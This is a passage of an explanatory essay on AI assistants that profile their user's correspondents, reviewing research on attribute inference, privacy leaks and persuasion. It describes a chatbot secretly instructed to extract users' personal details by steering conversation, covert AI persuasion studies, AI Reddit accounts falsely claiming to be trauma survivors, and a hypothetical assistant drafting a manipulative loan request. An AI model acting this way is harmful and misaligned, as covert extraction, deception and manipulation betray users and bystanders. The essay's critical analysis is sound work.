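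*Partner Personas Generation for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (Lu, Lam and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that was trained with partner personas but had to reply without them. It scored 16.91 and 24.29 on two measures of similarity to the real reply, slightly lower than the 17.21 and 24.62 scored by a model that had never had partner personas. This suggests that an assistant that depends on profiles may do slightly worse than a simpler one when Ana writes to somebody new, or to somebody who has refused to let it profile them.

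Their remedy was a second model that guessed the partner's persona. Many of the guesses were wrong. For example, the model described a carpenter who liked poker and had a wife and three children as a married financial analyst at a brewery who went to the casino at weekends. Even so, three annotators who compared replies in 70 test cases preferred the system with guessed personas to one with the true personas. They chose the guessing system 78% of the time when asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time.

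The comparison wasn't quite fair, since only the guessing system had extra training that rewarded replies for matching a persona. Even so, it shows why ratings of suggestions can't replace a test of the profile. The annotators were outsiders, so a false belief about a carpenter didn't affect them, but Ben would be less pleased with a lively message about the wrong job.

### What SocialMind's 38.3% measures

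Yang and colleagues report that SocialMind achieved 38.3% higher engagement than the best of four comparison systems, and that 95% of 20 participants were willing to use it. The two figures come from separate experiments, and the one that measured engagement involved no human conversation.

The first experiment used 50 samples from each of three public conversation datasets. One language model played the user, with help from the suggestions, and another played the partner. GPT-4o then rated the suggestions from 1 to 100, with both characters' true personas in its prompt.

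The prompt defines engagement as whether the suggestions "consider the conversational partner implicit personas". A high score therefore means the suggestions used what the system had stored about the partner. Yang and colleagues assume that such suggestions would make a real partner more engaged, but they did not test this. The comparison systems had no access to stored personas, so they could score well only if the partner's interests came up in conversation.

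The researchers also tested SocialMind without its personas. The full system scored 41.2% higher on engagement and 52.2% higher on personalization, which measures use of the user's persona. Since 41.2% is close to the 38.3% advantage over the best comparison system, the personas probably account for nearly all of that advantage. But the researchers removed both personas at once, so the results don't show how much the partner's persona contributed. Nor do they show whether either persona made for a better conversation, because the scoring favors suggestions that use them.

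A system could raise its personalization score by overusing personal details about the user. For the conversation with the professor at the conference, GPT-4o gave the suggestions 90 for personalization and wrote that they could have mentioned the user's knitting or singing of Broadway show tunes. Shin and colleagues' overuse score would penalise such a mention.

In the second experiment, 20 people wore the glasses during a face-to-face conversation and then filled in a questionnaire. Nearly 70% were satisfied with the suggestions, and 19 people (95%) said they would use the system. With a sample this small, that result is consistent with a true figure from about 76% to 99%. Nobody tried a version without personas, so we can't tell from the answers whether the profiles helped.

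The study reports no ratings from the wearers' conversation partners. The closest evidence comes from the wearers themselves, about 80% of whom said they would talk to someone else using such glasses. In the researchers' earlier survey of 60 people, 88.3% were willing to talk to someone with a virtual social assistant, but only 63.3% were willing when asked about one that might capture their image.

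### A fairer test of the user's profile

ASPECT's second experiment is better evidence, although it covers only the user's profile. Shang and colleagues gave each of the 20 employees ten workplace situations with three possible replies: one based on the profile the system had inferred, one based on the employee's self-ratings, and one from a model with no personal information. The employees ranked the replies without knowing which was which.

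Participants ranked the replies from the inferred profile first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the generic replies and 25.0% for those from self-ratings. The difference in rankings between the inferred-profile and generic replies was not statistically distinguishable from chance. On a five-point scale of how well a reply matched the way they would communicate, the inferred profile scored 3.33 and the generic version 3.09, a small gain that was only just distinguishable from chance.

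The profile may not be the only reason those replies did better, because their prompt also contained extracts from the employee's real conversations, which the other two lacked. The self-rating version had a style description in the same format but no extracts, and it came last. This fits Hong and Li's finding that a few old emails account for most of the improvement.

Ten employees clearly preferred the replies based on the inferred profile, but four preferred the generic ones, and one of the four complained that the profile-based reply was "the wrong personal". Employees tended to prefer generic replies for simple coordination, such as a last-minute change of schedule, so an assistant could reasonably leave the profile out of such messages.

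### A test plan for both people

To find out whether a profile of Ben is worth having, a developer could recruit pairs of people who already write to each other and who both consent, then test the profiles and the suggestions separately.

1. **Let the partner mark the profile.** Ben labels each entry about himself as true, out of date or false, and adds anything important that is missing. Carla, if she agrees, does the same for entries about her. The test should include traits that Ben doesn't have, to measure how often the assistant invents them.

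2. **Write each suggestion in four versions.** The assistant drafts the message with no profile, with Ana's profile, with both profiles, and with Ana's profile plus one from a different partner. Every version uses the same open thread. The version with the wrong partner's profile shows whether any gain comes from information about Ben or just from a prompt with more personal detail in it.

3. **Ask both people.** Ana says which version she would send and how much she would change. Ben says which he would most like to receive, and whether anything in it is wrong or intrusive. Neither knows which version is which. Afterwards, the developer shows Ben which details came from his profile and asks him again, since he may like a thoughtful message less when he finds out where the thought came from.

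4. **Recruit enough pairs.** If 60% of pairs really prefer the version with both profiles to the one with only Ana's, the test needs about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true figure is 55%, it needs nearly 800. Ten messages from the same pair don't count as ten pairs, because Ben's taste in messages will be much the same each time.

5. **Check errors by group.** The developer compares false reports and missed facts across age, language, religion and other groups, using details that participants choose to give. It is also worth separating people who are typical of their group from those who aren't, because the models in PersonaMem-v2 did worst on preferences that went against a stereotype.

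The developer should also decide beforehand how much weight to give a serious mistake. If the version with both profiles is slightly warmer in 50 messages but reveals Ben's medication in one, an average rating would hide that disclosure, which is the only result Ben cares about. If the version with both profiles does no better than the version with Ana's profile alone, there is no good reason to keep a profile of Ben.

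## Assessing what messages reveal about the person who wrote them

Ben told Ana that he was fasting and taking new tablets. He didn't tell her his religion or what the tablets were for. A language model can guess both, and an assistant can store the guesses in his profile next to the facts.

### From two messages to a diagnosis

A model can get from a harmless remark to a sensitive conclusion in steps that each look reasonable. Ben's messages might lead to these:

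| Message | Step | What else could be true |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm fasting" | He eats nothing during the day | He skips lunch but eats breakfast |
| | His reason is religious | He wants to lose weight |
| | He is Muslim | He belongs to another religion that has fasts |
| "Still on the new tablets" | The tablets stop him drinking | He doesn't want wine, and the tablets are a polite excuse |
| | He has a long-term illness | He is finishing a course of antibiotics |
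| | The illness is depression | He has one of the many other illnesses that people treat with tablets |

If each of the three steps about the tablets is right 70% of the time when the previous one is right, the chance that all three are right is $0.7^3$, or about 34%. The entry "Ben has depression" would be false about two times in three, even though no step seemed like a wild guess.

General knowledge can lead a model to extend a chain of inferences instead of rejecting it. Ramadan currently falls around February, so the November date of Ben's message is evidence against a Ramadan fast. But Muslims who miss days of Ramadan through illness can make them up later in the year. A model could use this to conclude that Ben was ill in February, and then treat the tablets as confirmation. But a man who was dieting and finishing his antibiotics would have sent the same two messages.

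Ben said he refused the wine because of his tablets, so the refusal tells us very little about what he believes. A model may still count it as a second piece of evidence about his religion, because many Muslims don't drink. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) lists this kind of mistake, turning several weak clues into one strong claim, among the possible reasons people reject what a model has extracted about a user. It also lists mistaking a temporary situation for a stable trait, which would be easy to do with a fast that lasts a month.

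If the guess is right, the profile contains something Ben chose not to tell Ana. She may see it, and so may other people. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) points out that an outsider can gain unauthorised access to an agent's accumulated record. A wrong guess can harm Ben too. If the profile wrongly lists depression, the assistant may suggest cautious, sympathetic messages, and Ana may worry and mention it to Carla. Ben can't correct an entry he has never seen, and if he did find out about it, he might have to reveal what the tablets are really for to clear it up.

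### Guessing personal attributes from ordinary text

Long before language models, researchers tried to infer writers' age and gender from their text, usually with programs built for that one task. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general language models could infer a much wider range of attributes without special training. In one example, a commenter complains about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the person lived in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this manoeuvre.

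The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of each writer. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy was 98% for sex, 86% for location, 78% for age and 63% for income. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed place names among other things, accuracy on location fell only to about 55%.

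The 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers when the text contained an answer. Staab and colleagues worked out the right answers by reading the Reddit users' profiles, not by asking the users. They had the help of forum names and web searches that the models didn't have, and they tested the models only on answers they felt at least "quite certain" about. The eight attributes did not include health or religion. For an uncommon illness, the rare-trait calculation in the previous section would apply even to a highly accurate model.

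Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out where its users lived and their age and sex. The simulated users had instructions not to reveal these details, but the chatbot still guessed 59.2% of them correctly by steering the conversation. An assistant that writes Ana's messages could do something similar to Ben by writing questions for her to send.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared models with people who had only the same material, invented social media posts with text and pictures, from which to infer 12 attributes. People were right 36.3% of the time on average, and the best model, a version of Gemini, was right 54.3% of the time. The gap was widest on attributes such as occupation, where Gemini scored 92% and people scored 55%. Attributes that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too, so the models seem to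 be better at the same kind of guessing rather than picking up signals that people can't see.

### Chat logs with the personal statements removed

Chatbot histories are closer to private correspondence than Reddit comments, which people post publicly for strangers. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Unlike Staab and colleagues, they could check guesses about these traits against the users' own answers.

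Before testing, they removed every message in which a model found a direct statement about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess these traits from the remaining messages. They report F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and a high score means that a model finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group.

| Attribute | Always giving the commonest answer | Simpler program | Llama 3.3 |
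|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When Llama correctly identified someone's gender or country, it usually needed only the first 5% of their messages. The country score is the least surprising of the three, because most Brazilians can be identified by their use of Portuguese, and the paper is unclear about whether place names were also removed. The age score is barely better than the simpler program's.

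Llama's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, technically skilled people as living in the West, fluent writers of English as American, and people with up-to-date interests as young. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It recognised 53% of the Pakistani users, often placing the others in the United States or Britain, and it identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Llama 3.3 is an older model, and a current one would probably score higher overall. But the people it misclassifies may still be those who don't fit the stereotypes, as in PersonaMem-v2.

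Religion matters more for Ben. Zaman and Garimella tested whether a model could infer the religion of 212 of the Indian users, and report a score of 0.71 from ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. But about 80% of Indians are Hindu, and in a group with that mix, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score 0.71. The participants may have had a different mix, but the ChatGPT result is weak evidence that a model can infer someone's religion from their chats.

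The evidence on personality is mixed. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small language models on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort users into three levels of each trait. On conversations about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms, so a baseline of 33% would become about 48%. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported that the best result for any trait was 60%. By contrast, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) found correlations close to zero between two larger models' ratings and how outgoing people said they were. The models also avoided the middle of the scale, so they would tend to rate a moderately outgoing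 person as either very outgoing or very reserved.

### Guesses that go beyond the evidence

The experiments so far asked models to guess. An assistant that is only supposed to be helpful may do it unprompted. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked for something personal, such as a birthday present or a dating profile. A separate model then sorted every claim about the user into one of four categories, which also work well for Ben's profile:

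| Category | Meaning | Example for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the person said | Is fasting this month |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | Would prefer a soft drink at dinner |
| Stereotype | Relies on what a group is usually like | Is Muslim |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the evidence | Lives alone |

Every model produced stereotyped or fabricated claims at a high rate, from 35% of all claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the small model Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 at 38.5%. Some of this comes from the tasks. Describing a stranger's flat from three facts requires making things up, and the average for that task was 59%, compared with 27% for choosing a present. Claims that went beyond the evidence also counted against the model even if they were true. Still, 27% is high for a task as ordinary as choosing a present, which Ana might ask for help with.

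When models checked their own claims, the labels within one model's output were moderately good at separating supported claims from unsupported ones. But the models that flagged the fewest claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims, although with only 12 models this could be chance. A developer could let a model filter its own entries about Ben, but a low number of flagged claims is a poor reason to choose a model.

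In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had the models update a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. Most models added between 5 and 15 new guesses per round, and the five that accumulated guesses fastest removed at most 5% of the earlier ones. The low removal rate is unsurprising because the prompt told the models to preserve existing entries. The result is still a warning about such prompts, since a developer who wants the assistant to remember Ben's tablets could easily write one.

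For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that showed 18 people what a model could infer from their ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 215 inferences, half chosen by them and half chosen by the tool as sensitive. They judged 77% accurate, while 22, about 10%, were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the role, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. The same could happen to Ben if he forwarded a leaflet about somebody else's medicine.

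Fifteen inferences were accurate but still made people uncomfortable. Most participants objected more to not having foreseen that the system could draw such conclusions than to the conclusions themselves. On average, participants were fairly comfortable with the chatbot company using the inferences (3.75 out of 5) but much less comfortable with outside services acting on them (2.34). One participant said they had accepted the loss of privacy when they chose the service. Ben couldn't say the same, because he never chose Ana's assistant, though no participant in the study rated an inference that a friend's assistant had made about them.

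### Why Ben's own settings can't protect him

*Interdependent privacy* means that one person's privacy depends on what other people choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models recognise such situations, describes two sources of it.

Some data concerns several people, such as a group photo or Ben's message about Carla leaving hospital, where he can't share his news without sharing hers. Other data concerns one person but is correlated with facts about somebody else, because friends tend to resemble each other and relatives share genes. If Carla told Ana that she had gone into hospital with a hereditary heart condition, an assistant could connect this with her brother Ben's new tablets. Ben's profile would then contain a guess about his heart, based mainly on a message he neither wrote nor saw.

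The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a company that used a survey to collect data through Facebook. The people who took the survey had agreed to it, but the company also collected data about their Facebook friends, who had not agreed and had no choice to make on the survey's consent page.

Ben is in the same position. He can turn off memory in his chatbot and keep Gemini out of his mailbox, but neither setting applies to the copies of his messages on Ana's phone. He can set messages to disappear after a week, which limits what an assistant can find if Ana installs it next year. But an assistant that is already running can extract the fact about the tablets the day the message arrives.

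Ben could also try to write more carefully, but he would have to recognize that even a message about lunch might reveal something about him, and people are bad at predicting what a model can infer. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to judge which personal details a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

He also has more contacts than Ana. If each of $n$ contacts independently enables a partner-profiling assistant with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them has done so is

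$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 30 contacts and a probability of 5%, this comes to 79%. The 5% is an assumption for the sake of illustration, not an estimate of how many people use such assistants. Other assumptions give these results:

| Share of people who enable it | 10 contacts | 30 contacts | 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

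The formula also assumes that contacts choose independently, which is probably false because friends and colleagues often take up the same products together. If Ben's 30 contacts were ten groups of three, and the members of each group always made the same choice, the chance at 5% would fall from 79% to 40%. But whenever he was exposed, at least three assistants would be involved instead of perhaps one. The formula also counts contacts who enable the assistant but never write to Ben, so it gives the chance that an assistant *could* profile him.

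It is hard to say whether 5% is too high or too low. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email or devices, even in return for a $200-a-month subscription. If everyone acted on that, 5% might be too high. But people don't always have to decide, since Siri on the 2026 version of macOS can already access any app the user hasn't excluded. Companies' default settings could easily matter more to Ben than his friends' opinions about privacy.

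### Other people's messages in chatbot conversations

People were sharing their friends' and colleagues' messages with chatbots before assistants could collect them automatically. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing what they wrote. When users wanted help writing a message, they often pasted in private texts and emails word for word, especially about work and money. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist in the same collection who pasted in other people's WhatsApp messages for help with an article. The people in all these messages ended up in a public dataset, although the curators had tried to remove personal details.

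Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how common this is. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label 5,000 conversations by sensitive topic, and one of the labels was "quoted emails and messages". They dropped that label because fewer than 70% of the examples they checked were correct. WildChat's users knew that they were sharing their conversations, so they may have behaved differently from ordinary customers.

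In the donated ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella's model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and classed 4% of those as being about family life and relationships. Many of these roughly 17,000 messages presumably contain information about a spouse, parent or child. This evidence is indirect and can't replace the missing figure, because the count leaves out colleagues' emails and friends' illnesses.

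Research has paid little attention to the people in those messages. In September 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when an assistant built for one user affects somebody else. They recorded the role of each additional person 123 times:

| How the other person was involved | Times recorded |
|---|---|
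| Used the assistant, or communicated with a user through it | 100 |
| Was nearby while it was listening, watching or acting | 15 |
| Appeared only in somebody else's data | 8 |

When Ana's assistant reads her old messages, Ben and Carla belong in the last row, which makes up 6.5% of the total. The figure measures what researchers have studied, so such cases aren't necessarily rare in life. A person who appears only in somebody else's mailbox is harder to recruit for an experiment than two people sharing a smart speaker. Chen and colleagues also excluded any study that didn't trace a specific risk to other people's involvement.

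*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) found a similar gap in a broader survey of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy. About 92% concerned models memorising their training data or ways to protect chats from direct leaks. Less than 8% concerned inference, leaks by agents or the gathering of scattered facts about a person. In the paper's classification of privacy incidents, the typical victim of inference is a bystander.

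### Whether this differs from ordinary gossip

People have always talked about their friends, and Ana needs no software to tell her mother about Ben's tablets or wonder about his religion. Ben knew when he wrote to her that she could remember what he said and might repeat it. He would probably be hurt if she forgot and poured him a glass of wine, so an assistant that reminds her helps her do what he would expect of a friend. Gossip can also be worse for him than a database, because it reaches people who know him, while hardly anyone at a technology company cares who he is.

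This argument works well when Ana looks up something Ben told her. She can already search her phone for "tablets", and an assistant that finds the same message saves her half a minute. The argument works less well for an assistant that keeps a profile.

One difference is how long the information lasts. By spring, Ana might not remember whether it was Ben or someone else who couldn't drink. A profile keeps the entry until somebody deletes it, and the company may also keep the conversation it came from. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in September 2025 Anthropic was extending its retention of consumer chats to five years for users who didn't opt out of training, and Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. A company may even have to keep chats that users delete, as when a US court ordered OpenAI to do so in May 2025.

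Search also makes it quick to answer questions that nobody would have bothered with before. Ana could always have reread ten years of messages to work out which of her friends might be ill, but it would have taken weeks, and she would have felt odd doing it. Staab and colleagues needed about 112 hours to label their Reddit profiles by hand, and estimated that a model was 240 times faster, which would reduce the work to about 28 minutes. A partner-profiling assistant does this kind of reading as part of its normal operation, even if Ana isn't curious.

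The gossip comparison is weakest for inferences. Ana can't gossip about Ben's diagnosis until someone tells her about it, but an assistant can infer one that Ben has told nobody, or one that he doesn't have. People jump to conclusions too, and a rumour can start being repeated as fact as quickly as a profile entry can. But when Ana suspects that something is wrong, she knows she is guessing and can ask Ben how he is, whereas "has depression" in his profile may look to her like something he once told her.

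## Telling helpful tailoring from manipulation

The same profile can help Ana please Ben or put pressure on him. Suppose her assistant makes these suggestions on different days:

1. Ana wants to take Ben out to dinner. The assistant proposes a restaurant that serves until late and has good soft drinks.
2. Ana needs somebody to feed her cat for a week. She drove Carla home from hospital yesterday, so the assistant advises her to ask Ben tonight, while he is likely to be grateful.
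3. Ana wants to borrow £2,000 from Ben. The assistant drafts: "After everything with Carla, you know how fast life can go wrong. I need to know I can count on you."

Most people would accept the restaurant suggestion but object to the message about the loan, although both use something Ben told Ana in confidence. They differ in how the information leads him to say yes.

### Three questions about a suggestion

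*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives someone facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper also distinguishes the harm of the attempt from the harm of the result. On this view, the loan message wrongs Ben even if he refuses to lend the money.

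Ana could therefore ask whether a suggestion works by informing Ben, whether it would still work if he knew why she chose it, and whose interests it serves.

| Suggestion | Does it work by informing Ben? | Would it survive his knowing? | Whose interests does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant | Yes, he can judge the offer for himself | Yes, he would probably be pleased | Both |
| The favour | Partly: the request is clear, but the timing gives him no reason to agree | Perhaps | Mostly Ana's |
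| The loan | No, Carla's illness has no bearing on whether Ana will repay him | No | Ana's |

The favour is the hard case because friends do return favours, and Ben may be glad of the chance. If Ana said, "I'm asking today because you owe me one," he could laugh and take the key. He would feel differently if he found out that she had offered Carla the lift because an assistant predicted it would make him say yes. The size of the request matters too, since gratitude is a reasonable motive for feeding a cat but a poor one for lending £2,000.

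None of the questions is enough alone. Leaving wine off the menu doesn't inform Ben of anything, but it does him no harm. A surprise party works only if he doesn't know about it, so the useful question is whether he would object when he found out. A message that frightens him into seeing a doctor may serve his interests while still bypassing his judgement. The question about interests also has to cover those of the company that makes the assistant. If the restaurant paid to be suggested, Ana may be passing on an advertisement without knowing it.

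Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested what happens when people learn how a chatbot is adapting to them. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset and each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In half of the conversations, the headset sent the chatbot their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Once they were told, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance.

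Over the whole study, however, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without, and the researchers found no clear sign that disclosure reduced this difference. People may therefore rate a tactic as less persuasive once they know about it and still be swayed by it. But the study is small, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so participants may have grown tired of the chatbot. The model was also told to infer the person's state only when it had the signals, so this instruction could explain part of the effect. Smart glasses could influence Ben in a similar way, since SocialMind already gives its model descriptions of the partner's expressions and gestures.

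### How much personal data adds to persuasion

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether personal data makes people easier to persuade. The clearest gain comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people had short debates with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents had basic facts about the participant, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties, which Gizmodo misreported as "64.4% more persuasive". It also raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

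*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect from personalisation. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, while others had training that also used details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

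Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment compared. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* explains that the debate experiment compared GPT-4 with human opponents, so its headline figure combines the effect of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 has over people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised models with models that had no personal data. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 without the data did about as well as humans, which suggests that the data helped but doesn't measure the difference between GPT-4 with and without it. The debate experiment also split its 900 participants across 12 conditions, or about 75 in each, so its estimate is imprecise.

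A model without a profile can also learn about people as they talk. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, someone mentions being a "lab tech" and the model adapts its argument to a scientific way of thinking. If models already do this without a profile, giving them a few demographic facts beforehand may add little. It is also hard to tell what worries a particular person from their age and political party. Ben's profile is more personal because it mentions his sister's illness.

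For *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people share an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. For some posts, a model read the author's last 100 public posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time and generic AI replies 16.8%. With only 478 posts in the analysis, that difference could easily be chance. Human comments earned a delta 2.7% of the time, but most of the AI replies' advantage did not come from profiling, since generic replies did almost as well as personalised ones and each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts.

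Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can make it less persuasive than not tailoring it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short charity appeals and let them donate from a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and others suited someone quite different. In the first study, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, readers gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after correctly tailored appeals, 11.1% after generic ones and 11.0% after mismatched ones. In both studies, people rated mismatched AI appeals as less persuasive than generic AI ones.

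None of these experiments used a profile inferred from the target's private messages to another person. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closest. Participants who already used AI supplied a document about their preferences, written by their usual assistant. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups, and for eight weeks one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. More than one group supplied the documents, so the experiment doesn't show what effect they had.

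The quiet approach failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. An assistant that helps Ana ask for a loan doesn't have this problem, because she has already decided to ask.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots remembered the earlier sessions, but this had no effect on most outcomes. In a final task about unusual uses for a household object, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible ideas, by 0.17 standard deviations, but no more of its impossible ones. The chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone, and it remembered what people had told it, not what they had written to a friend.

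So the effect of Ben's profile on a request from Ana is unknown. Small average effects on political opinions offer little reassurance, because the loan message uses a current fear and comes from a friend Ben trusts. But Ana already knows about Carla and could write the message unaided. The assistant may contribute only the idea and the wording, though someone who would never have thought of using Carla's illness might still send a draft that does.

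### When Ben learns or suspects that AI helped

Tailoring can also affect what Ben thinks of Ana. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which a total of 399 people imagined receiving a message from an acquaintance. Some messages had a label saying that AI had helped write them. The label made senders seem less warm when they thanked or apologized, but not when they boasted or blamed somebody.

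Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, not as evidence that the sender is cold. If Ben learned that the assistant had suggested "How's Carla getting on?", he might give Ana less credit for asking without concluding that she doesn't care. He also has years of other evidence about her, while the participants were judging an imaginary sender. Participants were told only that AI had helped with the writing, so the studies don't show how Ben would react to learning that the question came from a profile of him.

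Ben may also guess wrong. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work on tasks in small text chats that sometimes included undisclosed AI teammates. Participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also labelled 27.6% of the humans as AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They relied on unreliable cues, such as quick, fluent replies. Ben knows how Ana writes, so he might do better than strangers, unless her assistant imitates her well. But he could also suspect a thoughtful message that she wrote herself.

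Suggested replies can also increase people's trust in their conversation partners, possibly because the suggestions use more positive language, according to earlier work described in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026). In another study the paper cites, AI rephrasing made political discussions seem better to the partners without systematically changing their positions on policy.

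In their own experiment, 711 people discussed controversial subjects in small groups and could switch groups between rounds. When the suggestions were based only on the user's own position, people continued to sort themselves by opinion much as before. When the suggestions were also based on the other members' perspectives, discussions became more positive and people sorted themselves less. Telling people to consider others' perspectives without giving them suggestions had no detectable effect on the sorting. This is some of the best evidence that an assistant can benefit both sides by considering the partner, but the assistant needed only the partner's point of view on one subject, not a lasting profile of their private life.

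### Evidence of misuse

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) uses the term in its title for an AI agent helping its user manipulate another person. The agent might maintain a false identity, record signs that the person is vulnerable, or schedule messages that make them more dependent. Each step can look like ordinary relationship advice. An assistant that profiles the people its user talks to already does some of these things for innocent reasons.

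There seems to be no well-documented case of someone using an assistant's stored profile of a partner to defraud or control them. The evidence varies by setting:

- **Dating:** Products already profile possible partners. Tan and colleagues describe Clawdr, which lets an agent build a profile, assess compatibility and swipe on the user's behalf. This shows that the capability exists, but it isn't evidence of abuse.
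- **Fraud:** Research on romance scams describes criminals who build trust in stages before they ask for money. Most of it concerns human scammers. Some newer work covers AI-generated identities and deepfakes, but these don't require a profile inferred from the victim's messages.
- **Negotiation:** If Ben were selling his car, an assistant could find a message in which he told Ana that he needed the money by Friday. The risk is easy to describe, but the studies of persuasion above did not test it.
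- **Controlling relationships:** The evidence comes from invented requests, such as asking how to keep someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. These show what a model will help with, not how often people ask.

The lack of cases could mean that such misuse is rare, or that victims seldom find out why a message affected them so strongly.

The Reddit experiment is better documented, although researchers ran it on strangers. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that some of the AI accounts claimed to be rape survivors or to work with trauma patients. The researchers had said that one of them reviewed every comment to prevent harmful or unethical content. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) covered criticism that participants had not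 given informed consent. The university initially stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Human review therefore didn't stop deception that the reviewers were willing to accept. Similarly, requiring Ana to approve a draft protects Ben from deception only if she objects to deceiving him.

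### Safeguards on the suggestion

An assistant could refuse to help with a manipulative message, but it would have to recognise one first. Tan and colleagues point out that the same subject can call for opposite responses. Someone who asks about pressure to keep a relationship secret may want to apply that pressure or escape from it.

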